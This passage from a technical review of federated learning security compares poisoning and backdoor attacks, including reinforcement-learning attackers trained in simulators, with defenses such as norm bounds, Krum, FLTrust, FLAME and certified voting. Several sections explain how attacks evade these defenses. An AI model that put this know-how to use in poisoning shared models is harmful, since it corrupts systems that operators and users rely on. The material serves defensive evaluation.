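An attacker takes part in too few rounds of the real system to learn a policy by trial and error. If 5 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 10 at random each round, at least one malicious client takes part in about 42% of rounds, or roughly 200 times in 500 rounds. Training a policy can take tens of thousands of steps. Li, Sun and Zheng's attackers therefore train in a simulated copy of the system.

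They know the server's aggregation rule, its learning rate, the number of clients, the share picked per round and the length of training. They don't see honest clients' data or updates. The attack has three overlapping phases:

1. In rounds 1 to 100, the attackers estimate the clients' data. They subtract successive shared models to get an average gradient, then adjust random images until these produce a gradient in nearly the same direction. A small network trained on the attackers' own images removes some of the remaining noise.
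2. In rounds 1 to 400, they train the policy. Simulated honest clients draw from the reconstructed images and the attackers' own data, and a simulated server applies the real aggregation rule.
3. From round 100 on, the malicious clients use the latest version of the policy in the real system.

A policy that chose every entry of an update would take too long to train. Instead, the attackers search for a harmful model w′ by increasing

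(1 − λ) · F(w′) + λ · cos(w′ − w, g)

where w is the shared model, F is the loss on the estimated data and g is a typical honest update. They multiply the change w′ − w by a factor γ and send the result. The policy sets only λ, γ and the number of search steps. This is the penalty method again, except that the policy can choose a new balance between harm and stealth in each round. The attack covers only a small family of possible updates, so it may miss the most harmful one.

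### Results against norm bounds and trust scores

The main experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the server picked 10 per round. On MNIST, the attack quickly raised the test error rate under Krum to about 0.90. It raised the error rate to about 0.50 on average when the server clipped updates to a length of 2 and then took the median. Older attacks did less damage even though two of them could see honest updates.

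The value of planning was clear around round 200, when the server happened to pick five malicious clients at once. Accuracy fell sharply under every attack, but it soon recovered under the older attacks and stayed low under the learned one. The learned attack worked with eight malicious clients but not with seven.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the same attack on more defenses, again with 20% of clients malicious, in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (AAAI 2025). The table compares test error rates under this attack with those under the strongest of three hand-designed attacks, one of them from Fang and colleagues. AdaAggRL is the paper's own defense.

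| Defense | MNIST (q = 0.5), hand-designed | MNIST (q = 0.5), learned | CIFAR-10, hand-designed | CIFAR-10, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| FLTrust | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Krum | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Clipping, then median | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| AdaAggRL | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The MNIST result for FLTrust contradicts its original adaptive test, in which the error rate on the same kind of data was only 0.06. Every client took part in every round of that test, while the share of malicious clients varied between rounds in this experiment. A plausible explanation for the gap is that the trained attacker plans over rounds. The varying share of malicious clients cannot explain it alone, because the hand-designed attacks faced the same variation and also reached only 0.06.

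The learned attack was not always the strongest. Against norm clipping on MNIST, Fang and colleagues' attack raised the error rate to 0.90, compared with 0.51 for the learned one. A tester should therefore run both kinds.

The reported figures for the learned attack may be imprecise. Several of the accuracies, including those for FLTrust and Krum on MNIST, are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that they come from a small batch of test images. With only 32 images, an error rate of 0.56 would have a standard error of about 0.09, which is far too small to explain the difference between 0.06 and 0.56.

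### Learning to plant a backdoor

*Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a reinforcement learning policy to tune the settings of a fixed two-step attack. The attacker's reward depends on the model's loss on both ordinary and triggered inputs.

In the first step, the malicious client trains on a mix of clean and poisoned data. The policy chooses the share of poisoned examples, the batch size, the number of training steps and the learning rate. In the second step, the client compares the poisoned update with one trained on clean data. In each layer, it takes the fraction α of entries that differ most and changes them by

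p_i ← p_i − β(p_i − b_i)

where p_i is an entry of the poisoned update and b_i the same entry of the clean one. With β = 0.5, a poisoned entry of 0.9 and a clean entry of 0.1 give 0.5. The policy chooses α and β too, so it sets six numbers in total.

The experiments had 100 clients with IID data, 5 of them malicious, and the server picked 10 per round. The comparison attack was Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor without model replacement.

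- Under Krum and the median, the learned attack reached a backdoor success rate of about 100% within 100 rounds and stayed there. The comparison attack fluctuated and never became as strong.
- Under a norm bound, the learned attack reached about 100% after 220 rounds, while the comparison attack never exceeded 50%. The paper gives the bound as 0.05 in one place and 0.02 in another.
- The learned attack also got past two defenses that the server applies to the finished model. Neuron clipping limits how strongly neurons can respond, and pruning removes suspicious neurons. Both weakened the comparison attack. The learned attack survived because its simulator included these defenses when calculating the reward.

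The learned backdoor also persisted after the attack ended. In a test with plain averaging, the attackers stopped after 100 rounds, and at round 300 the backdoor still worked 80% of the time. Backdoors from Neurotoxin and two other attacks all worked less than 40% of the time at that point.

These results extend the evidence against norm bounds, but the paper does not test trust scores or clustering. The IID data also helped the attackers, who used only their own data in the simulator. On uneven data, their examples would have been less representative of other clients' data.

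### What the simulator must get right

Li, Sun and Zheng prove a bound on how much the attacker can lose by training on a wrong estimate of the clients' data. If the estimated distribution is within a distance δ of every honest client's distribution, the loss in total reward is at most

2Hεδ · [(L + L_v) · L_z · η + 2L]

Here H is the number of attack steps, ε the share of honest clients and η the server's learning rate. L, L_v and L_z limit how quickly the training loss, the attacker's expected future reward and the gradient can change, respectively. The Wasserstein distance δ is the least average distance by which examples must move to turn one distribution into the other.

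A single estimate cannot match every client when data is non-IID, so δ stays above zero. With a typical learning rate, the bound grows in proportion to δ · √H · ε/(1 − ε). The last factor is 4 when 20% of clients are malicious and 19 when 5% are, so a smaller group of attackers needs a much better estimate for the same guarantee. But the theorem assumes plain averaging, full participation and a strongly convex loss, so its guarantee does not extend to neural networks protected by a robust defense.

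A rough estimate was often enough. In one MNIST test, attackers who trained the policy only on their own 200 images kept the error rate at 0.80 or higher. Adding reconstructed images raised it above 0.90. Preventing attackers from reconstructing data would therefore not have stopped the attack.

Being wrong about the defense weakens an attack much more. Li, Wu and colleagues trained a backdoor policy in a simulator that used plain averaging, then applied it to a server with a norm bound, and the attack failed. The simulator did not discourage large updates, so the policy had learned to send ones that the real server could easily neutralize.

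That failure is weak evidence that the norm bound works, because the same kind of attack succeeded when the simulator included the bound. The simulator in a test should therefore run the real server's code and settings. The paper suggests that attackers who lack this information could prepare for the worst plausible defense or keep adjusting the policy during real training, but it does not test either idea.

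Computation also limits the attack. The backdoor policy trained for 80,000 steps. If each step simulates one round, this equals 160 runs of 500 rounds. Training the two groups of settings in turn gave a success rate of nearly 100% against Krum, while training them together for the same number of steps gave only about 80%.

The attackers can do much of this work while they wait for the server, which in a real deployment often takes 1 to 10 minutes to collect each round's updates. At that rate, the first 100 rounds of the untargeted experiments would last about 2 to 17 hours. Simulated rounds have no such delay, and the attackers can run many of them in parallel.

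### Committing to a defense that expects a response

A server can also use reinforcement learning to choose a defense, but training only against fixed attacks is risky. Suppose the error rate under a known attack is 0.05 with defense A and 0.10 with defense B, so the server chooses A. If an attacker who sees this choice can switch to another attack that raises the error rate to 0.60 under A but only 0.15 under B, the server should have chosen B.

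In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower chooses the best response. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)*, make the server the leader and have it learn settings for existing defenses, such as the norm bound, the amount of trimming and a cosine threshold. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) develop the method further in *Meta Stackelberg Game*.

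The server doesn't know which type of attack it will face, so it looks for a policy that it can adapt quickly. Let θ be the policy's parameters, ξ the attack type and J_D the server's expected reward. The server solves

maximize over θ: E[J_D(θ + η∇J_D, φ*_ξ, ξ)]

The term η∇J_D is one step of the server's adaptation to the attack it encounters, and φ*_ξ is the attacker's best response to the adapted policy. The expectation averages over the possible attack types.

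The server pre-trains its policy in a simulator with 10 clients. In each of 100 iterations, it samples 10 attacks, adapts its policy to each one, lets the attacker improve its response, and updates the common starting policy. The simulator's images come from a generative model based on a root dataset of 100 examples for MNIST or 200 for CIFAR-10.

During real training, the server adapts the policy for the first 50 rounds on MNIST or 100 on CIFAR-10. It cannot directly measure the damage on clients' data, so it estimates its reward from generated images, blurred reconstructions of client data and triggers it infers from the shared model. Reconstructing client data undermines the privacy of federated learning.

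Li, Li and colleagues prove that pre-training converges to an approximate equilibrium. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many iterations and 16 times as many samples per iteration, or 64 times as many samples overall. The proof assumes that whatever helps the attacker hurts the server. This holds for untargeted attacks, but a backdoor attacker also wants good performance on ordinary inputs.

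### The margin that the learned defense kept

On MNIST, plain averaging had an average test error rate of 0.10 without an attack. The learned defense had an error rate of 0.13 under the learned untargeted attack, keeping about 96% of the no-attack accuracy. Its error rate was also 0.13 against a simpler version of that attack and against an adaptive version of Fang and colleagues' attack, neither of which was part of the server's pre-training.

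The table shows average backdoor success rates on MNIST after 250 rounds. CRFL combines a norm bound with noise.

| Attack | Krum | CRFL | Learned defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 83% | 43% | 1% |
| DBA (split trigger) | 44% | 22% | 23% |
| Learned backdoor | 99% | 90% | 21% |

The defense needed both pre-training and adaptation. Under an attack that pushes the combined update against the honest one, its error rate on MNIST was 0.10 with both, 0.39 without adaptation and 0.59 without pre-training. Reducing the root data from 100 examples to 20, which left two digits unrepresented, raised the error rate to 0.31.

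A comparison on CIFAR-10 shows why the server might benefit from tuning several defenses together. Against DBA, a fixed norm bound of 0.2 gave an error rate of 0.37 and a backdoor success rate of nearly 100%. Tightening the bound to 0.05 reduced the success rate to 44% but raised the error rate to 0.64. A learned defense trained only on fixed attacks had an error rate of 0.33 and a success rate of 28%.

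The margin was much smaller when the server did not know the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the learned backdoor still worked nearly 50% of the time at the end of training. Inferring triggers and client data during training helped considerably but did not fully remove the backdoor. When the server knew the trigger but not the target label, the defense was unstable because it sometimes protected the wrong label.

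The order of training also favored the server. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor tests and some of the untargeted ones, the attacker trained against the server's pre-trained policy before the first round. The server then adapted its policy, while the attacker kept the one it had learned. An attacker who kept learning would be closer to the follower in the equation, who responds to the server's adapted policy.

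AdaAggRL raises the same question. Its server reconstructs sample data from each client's update and checks whether this data resembles the client's earlier data and the average across clients. A learned policy sets the weight of each comparison and the cutoff. A round on CIFAR-10 took 7.2 seconds, compared with 3.7 for norm clipping. AdaAggRL's error rates in the earlier table are low, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues leave attacks on adaptive defenses to future work. They suggest an attacker could look for harmful updates whose reconstructed data stays stable, which would be the obvious next test.

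A server can also learn to switch between aggregation rules. *FedStrategist* (2025) chooses among plain averaging, the median and Krum in each round. With 5 of 20 clients malicious, Krum failed completely on very uneven data, and no fixed rule was best in every setting. The experiment used a standard large-update attack, so it does not show how well switching works against an attacker who anticipates it.

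### Learned attackers from 2025 and related methods

In *POLAR*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier reinforcement-learning attacks require too much computing for practical federated learning. Their attacker learns only which layers to poison and does not need to know the defense. It gives each layer a probability of selection, tries 50 random selections at a time and measures how well the backdoor works with each one. It then raises the probabilities of layers in successful selections, with a penalty intended to keep the number of selected layers small.

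The table compares average backdoor success rates on non-IID CIFAR-10 with those of Zhuang and colleagues' attack, which selects layers by a fixed procedure.

| Defense | VGG19, fixed procedure | VGG19, POLAR | ResNet-18, fixed procedure | ResNet-18, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 60% | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| FLTrust | 62% | 78% | 84% | 88% |
| FLDetector | 85% | 88% | 97% | 96% |
| Multi-Krum | 41% | 83% | 88% | 91% |

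POLAR improved on the older attack mainly on VGG19. Its large gain against Multi-Krum partly reflects a weak rerun of the older attack, which had reached 76% in Zhuang and colleagues' own test. Under FLAME on VGG19, POLAR also reduced ordinary accuracy to 52%, compared with 63% for the older attack, and this larger drop could alert an operator.

The attacker plans ahead less than the method's description suggests. In the published algorithm, it scores each selection on its own local model before sending anything, so the server's response affects learning only through the next shared model. The results also depend heavily on the settings. Against RLR on ResNet-18, doubling the penalty raised the acceptance rate for malicious updates from 93% to 97% but cut the backdoor success rate from 91% to 38%. An attacker who did not know the defense would have trouble choosing the right penalty.

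*A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies meta-learning to the attack. Yu and colleagues consider this attack, among others, too resource-intensive. In *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning* (2025), attackers use remembered losses to adjust harmful noise in a system that already adds noise for privacy. This attack improved on randomly chosen malicious devices by 6.8% against detectors based on update length, 12.6% against those based on accuracy and 13.8% against those based on both.

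Attackers can also plan across training rounds without learning a policy. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) uses control theory to steer the shared model toward a chosen bad model at an adjustable speed. *BadSampler* (2024) lets a malicious client do harm without changing its data or labels, by selecting the examples on which the current model does worst and otherwise training normally.

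*Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues, describes an attack that imitates honest updates with a graph autoencoder, a generative model that learns how items relate to each other and can produce new ones with similar relationships. The attacker eavesdrops on honest clients' uploads, learns how their models are correlated and generates malicious models from those patterns. The attacker needs no training data but must be able to read other clients' uploads, which encrypted connections would normally prevent.

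## Deciding whether a reported margin is real

In three published tests on MNIST, FLTrust's error rate under attack was 0.06, 0.56 and 0.89. Roughly a fifth of the clients were malicious in each test, but the attacks, the number of rounds and the way the server picked clients differed. An operator therefore has to check which of a test's conditions match the real system before relying on the reported margin.

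### How many attackers reach a round

When a server picks clients at random, the malicious share varies from round to round. Suppose the client population is large, a fraction p of it is malicious, and the server picks n clients. The chance that exactly k of them are malicious is

Pr(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. Among 10 clients, a malicious majority means six or more. With p = 0.2, the chance of exactly six is 0.0055 and the chance of more than six is 0.0009, so about one round in 157 has a malicious majority. With p = 0.05, it is about one round in 363,000. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is 99.8% at the higher share and 0.3% at the lower one.

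When most clients are honest, sampling more of them per round makes a malicious majority less likely. If 20% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round instead of 10, they form a majority in only about one round in two million. A clustering defense that fails in a simulation with 10 clients per round may therefore work on a server that picks hundreds, even at the same malicious share.

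Many experiments avoid this variation by putting the same number of attackers in every round. Chen and colleagues object that this exaggerates the danger. They calculate that if a server picks 10% of clients each round, the chance of an attack lasting five rounds is only 1 in 100,000. That is correct for a single attacker, but if 10 of 100 clients collude, the chance that at least one of them is picked in each of five given rounds is about 13%.

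A fixed schedule can also make a defense look stronger than it is. With 10% of clients malicious and 10 picked per round, it puts exactly one attacker in each round. Random selection puts none in 35% of rounds and two or more in 26%. The rounds without attackers give honest clients time to undo a backdoor, but filters are most likely to fail in rounds with two or more attackers.

### The case that the danger is overstated

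*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that experiments assume far more malicious clients than a real system would face. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones.

Breaking into phones and keeping control of them is expensive. An attacker could buy cheap phones for about $25 each, rent a botnet or build one, but would also have to evade malware checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. The same access could be used for account theft, ad fraud or ransomware. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore consider a malicious share of at most 0.01% realistic for attackers who manipulate updates directly. They allow 0.1% for attackers who only poison a device's training data, which requires less access.

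They tested untargeted attacks at these shares on non-IID data. The table shows the accuracy of plain averaging, with no defense.

| Dataset | Clients | Picked per round | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Manipulated updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

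With a norm bound, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the same attacks reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point. Even when 1% of clients were malicious, the drop was below one point in most settings. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients manipulating their updates, accuracy fell by less than five points with the norm bound and did not fall with the other two defenses. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that a norm bound is enough for production systems. Norm bounding needs little more computation than plain averaging, while the computation for Multi-Krum grows with the square of the number of clients in a round, and a round can include up to 5,000 clients.

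In one study, poisoned data had no effect in simulations of federated learning systems whose clients are banks or hospitals. The researchers also consider direct manipulation unlikely in such systems, because these clients have contracts and professionally maintained software.

The results for defended servers are strong evidence about untargeted attacks when the share of malicious clients is very low. The results for plain averaging are weaker evidence, because Shejwalkar and colleagues measure the best accuracy that the model reaches in any round. Against plain averaging, their attacker multiplies its update by a huge number, such as 10²⁰, so a single malicious client ruins the model as soon as the server picks it. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 clients per round for 500 rounds, the chance that it picks a malicious client at least once is about 92%. The 73.4%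 accuracy on FEMNIST therefore mostly reflects how good the model was before the attack. A server could match that accuracy only by noticing the collapse and restoring an earlier model.

The CIFAR-10 attacker also could not exist in a real system of 1,000 clients, because its 0.01% share would be a tenth of a client. For FEMNIST, the paper gives the loss from manipulated updates as 10 points in one place and about 2 in another.

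The argument also leaves out backdoors, which can work even when the share of compromised clients is as small as it would be in production. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction backdoor needed only 0.01% of clients, and Yoo and Kwak's rare-word backdoor needed only 0.1%.

### Whether attackers can simply create clients

Xie and colleagues reply that an attacker does not have to break into anyone's phone, because it can register emulated ones as clients.

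Shejwalkar and colleagues explicitly assume that the operator prevents attackers from running millions of fake accounts. They argue that an operator who cannot do this should improve its device checks before deploying federated learning. They cite a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. This is evidence that people create fake accounts on an enormous scale and that a large platform can find many of them, but it does not measure how many emulated phones would pass a device check.

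Neither paper measures what share of clients is malicious in a deployed federated system. Shejwalkar and colleagues took their limits from surveys and discussions among specialists. Xie and colleagues pointed to emulation tools but did not try to register fake clients with a real service. The dispute is therefore mostly about how well a particular operator controls registration.

The low-share argument also depends on the size of the system. At $25 per phone, buying 0.01% of a billion devices would cost $2.5 million. For an app with 10,000 genuine clients, an attacker could buy 2,500 phones for $62,500 and control 20% of the enlarged population. Emulated phones would presumably cost much less. The argument is therefore convincing for a very large service with reliable device checks, but not for a small one that lets anyone join.

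The range between the shares of attacker-controlled clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic and those in the main PoisonedFL experiments matters in practice. PoisonedFL broke a norm bound on CIFAR-10 with 60 fake clients, about 5% of the total. The reassuring results for norm bounds only cover shares up to about 1%, and come from attacks that do not keep pushing in one fixed direction. A useful next test would be to run PoisonedFL at shares between 0.1% and 5% for several thousand rounds.

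### Test choices that reversed a verdict

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defenses. About 30% used only MNIST, about half used IID data, and about 40% relied on simple attacks such as label flipping or random noise. Only 24% tested the cross-device setting, in which a server picks a small fraction of a large population of clients.

They re-tested three defenses to see how much such choices matter. Most of the results below are for the trimmed mean under the attack by Fang and colleagues, with 20% of clients malicious.

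- **Dataset.** The attack reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST but by about 50 on CIFAR-10. An MNIST test alone would have made the trimmed mean look almost perfectly robust.
- **Local training.** When clients took one gradient step per round for 2,000 rounds, the attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81%. When they trained longer in each round, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the attack reduced this only to 96%.
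- **Data split.** On Fashion-MNIST, making the data more uneven with the parameter q reduced accuracy under attack from 84% to 75%. Doing so with a Dirichlet distribution reduced it from 80% to 59%, although accuracy without an attack fell by only two points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's stronger attack brought it down to 51%.

The two ways of splitting data give different results because q sorts clients into groups with similar data, so honest clients still have close neighbors, and nearly all of them have examples of every class. With a Dirichlet distribution, both the amount of data and the number of classes vary widely from client to client, which makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

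Khan and colleagues recommend fast training because it gives attackers less time. That is sensible for an operator, but a short test can end before slow damage appears, as may have happened in *XFED*'s re-test of PoisonedFL.

The choice of attack changed the verdict on FLDetector. Khan and colleagues' attacker copies the server's prediction of its next update, adds a harmful part and sends

g_t = g_{t−1} + H(w_t − w_{t−1}) + P

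where H is an estimate of how the client's gradient changes with the model w. The harmful part is the vector P, and its length is the average gap between honest clients' predicted and actual updates. At least some malicious clients escaped detection in all but one of the settings, and on FEMNIST all of them did. FLDetector also needs a history for each client, which a server in the cross-device setting usually lacks.

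A large-scale test can also make simple averaging look safe. On a Stack Overflow language dataset with about 342,000 users and 50 picked per round, Fang and colleagues' attack did serious damage when 20% of clients were malicious but none when fewer than 2% were, even under a simple average. This does not show that averaging is safe, because at 2% the average round includes one malicious client, and model replacement needs only one. The server also used the optimizer Adam, which rescales each parameter's step and may have limited the damage.

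Chen and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors with randomly selected clients, 1% to 10% of clients malicious, uneven data, slow devices and failed connections. Several attacks that had been strong almost everywhere in idealized conditions became erratic. On Texas100, a dataset of tabular records, edge-case backdoors still worked well, while model replacement, DBA and Neurotoxin were much weaker. On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, several backdoors remained strong. Model replacement was at a disadvantage because attackers could not scale up their updates. The server had no defense, so these results show the general danger of the attacks but don't measure any defense's margin.

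### When the attacker knows everything

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker see every honest update and all the defense's settings. It looks for the smallest number of malicious clients, out of 20, that can plant a backdoor in a ResNet-18 model trained on CIFAR-10.

The tests also included a second stage, in which the server fine-tunes the model on 2,000 clean images, about 4% of the training data. The filters are meant to catch large changes, and the fine-tuning is meant to erase small ones. Multi-Metrics, a defense from 2023, ranks updates by three distance measures and keeps the best 30%.

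| Defense | Fewest attackers, defense alone | Fewest attackers, with fine-tuning | Backdoor success with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | 1 | 4 | 68% with 4 attackers |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 27% with 8 attackers |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 14% with 8 attackers |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 36% with 8 attackers |

The combination of FLAME and fine-tuning did best, but its accuracy was 75%, versus about 85% for an undefended model under attack. The result also depends on a theoretical argument by Fenaux and colleagues that the best attack on the filter must also be the best attack on the combination, because it makes the largest change that can pass the filter. But two changes of the same size can differ in how well they survive fine-tuning. A harder test would have the attacker simulate the fine-tuning and train the backdoor to survive it.

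The results also varied with the data and model size. On non-IID data, FLAME on its own withstood more attackers than before, failing at four, while Multi-Metrics failed at two. On MNIST, with a much smaller model, FLAME on its own did not fail until there were eight attackers. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is harder to conceal in a small model, but the task was also easier, so the test does not show which explains the result.

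### Starting points, baselines and pass marks

Starting a run from a trained model tends to favor backdoor attackers and can hide how much a tight norm bound hurts training. Training from scratch exposes that harm, but the run may end before a slow attack has had time to work.

The baseline for a defense should be plain averaging with no attacker, as in FLTrust's original tests, because comparing a defense only with itself doesn't show how much accuracy the defense itself loses. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with no attacker. Plain averaging and the norm bound both achieved 86.6%, Multi-Krum 86.2%, DnC 86.1%, the median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%.

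For backdoors, the verdict can also depend on the cutoff for success. Fenaux and colleagues count a defense as unbroken if the backdoor success rate stays below 50%, Krauß and Dmitrienko count an attack as successful only above 60%, and Zhuang and colleagues count an attack as failed only below 10%. Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning, at a 36% backdoor success rate, passes by the first two standards but not by the third, and that rate would be hard to accept in a model that screens for malware.

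### What a certified defense guarantees

An experiment covers only the attacks that someone tried. A certified defense comes with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits. The accuracy figures are related as follows, if all of them refer to the same system and malicious share:

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the worst possible attack ≤ accuracy under the strongest attack tried

A better attack can lower a figure measured in experiments, as happened to FLTrust on MNIST, but it cannot lower a proven bound unless the proof or its assumptions are wrong.

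*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) obtains such a guarantee by training many models instead of one. In one version, the server divides the clients into separate groups by user ID and trains a model for each group. The models then vote on how to classify each input.

A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, and so change only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. With m malicious clients, the result therefore cannot change if

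n₁ − n₂ > 2m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of votes for the top two labels. The guarantee covers untargeted attacks and backdoors alike, because it does not depend on what the malicious clients send.

With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, the method had a certified accuracy of 81% on evenly distributed MNIST data when 100 clients were malicious. This means the correct label led by more than 200 votes on 81% of test images. No test image can be certified once 25% of clients are malicious, because 250 attackers in different groups could tie even a unanimous vote.

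The group size determines how many attackers the method can tolerate. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) used an earlier version with 500 random groups of 10 clients, and certified 88% accuracy on MNIST with 20 of 1,000 clients malicious. When 2% of clients are malicious, about 82% of groups contain no attacker. When about 6.7% are malicious, only half of the groups contain no attacker, and the guarantee disappears. Smaller groups tolerate more attackers, but each model then learns from less data. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, this earlier version reached 74.2% accuracy without an attack, 12.4 points below plain averaging.

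The guarantee also holds only for a limited number of malicious clients, so it does not settle the dispute about fake clients. Xie and colleagues object that certified accuracy falls to zero with a moderate number of malicious clients, which someone could create by running emulators on a laptop.

*CRFL* (2021) gives a narrower guarantee. The server clips the shared model's parameters and adds noise during training, then classifies each input by a vote among noisy copies of the finished model. The proof gives conditions under which the predicted class is the same as it would be if the model had been trained without the backdoor. Cao and colleagues point out that the proof covers only one particular backdoor attack and assumes a limit on how much malicious clients change their data. The guarantee no longer applies if even one client exceeds that limit.

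More noise widens CRFL's guarantee but reduces accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that CRFL could stop the F3BA attack only with enough noise to cause a large loss of accuracy. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison, CRFL's accuracy was 64.1% even without an attack.

### The defenses compared

The table lists the most damaging attack found for each kind of defense, but the conditions differ too much for a ranking. The entries for MESAS, FLTrust and FLAME need particular care. Only the designers of MESAS have tested it adaptively. Fenaux and colleagues expect an optimized attack to defeat it, and note that its code is not public. The shorter re-test in *XFED* found far smaller losses from PoisonedFL for FLTrust and FLAME.

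| Defense | Attacker's goal | Strongest attack found | Conditions | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | Untargeted | PoisonedFL | MNIST, 240 fake and 1,200 genuine clients | Accuracy fell from 98% to 10% |
| Norm bound | Backdoor | Update scaled to the exact bound | CIFAR-10, 1 of 20 clients malicious | Accuracy 88%, backdoor success 90% |
| Trust score (FLTrust) | Untargeted | PoisonedFL | MNIST, 240 fake and 1,200 genuine clients | Accuracy fell from 97% to 11% |
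| Trust score (FLTrust) | Backdoor | Separate length limit for each layer | Non-IID data, 1 of 10 clients malicious in each round | Backdoor success at least 92% |
| Clustering (FLAME) | Untargeted | PoisonedFL | MNIST, 240 fake and 1,200 genuine clients | Accuracy fell from 97% to 11% |
| Clustering (FLAME) | Backdoor | Separate length limit for each layer | Non-IID CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 clients malicious in each round | Backdoor success 97% |
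| Spectral (DnC) | Untargeted | BAPerturb | CIFAR-10, malicious share below 50% | Accuracy 15% |
| Spectral (DnC) | Backdoor | Separate length limit for each layer | Non-IID data, 1 of 10 clients malicious in each round | Backdoor success at least 92% |
| Six measurements (MESAS) | Backdoor | Adaptation to several measurements at once | Designers' own test | Adapted attacks failed |
| FLAME with fine-tuning | Backdoor | Attack optimized against FLAME | CIFAR-10, 8 of 20 clients malicious | Accuracy 75%, backdoor success 14% |
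| Learned defense (meta-Stackelberg) | Backdoor | Learned backdoor | CIFAR-10, server does not know the trigger | Backdoor success nearly 50% |
| Voting among groups (FLCert) | Any | Any | MNIST, 100 of 1,000 clients malicious | Accuracy certified to be at least 81% |
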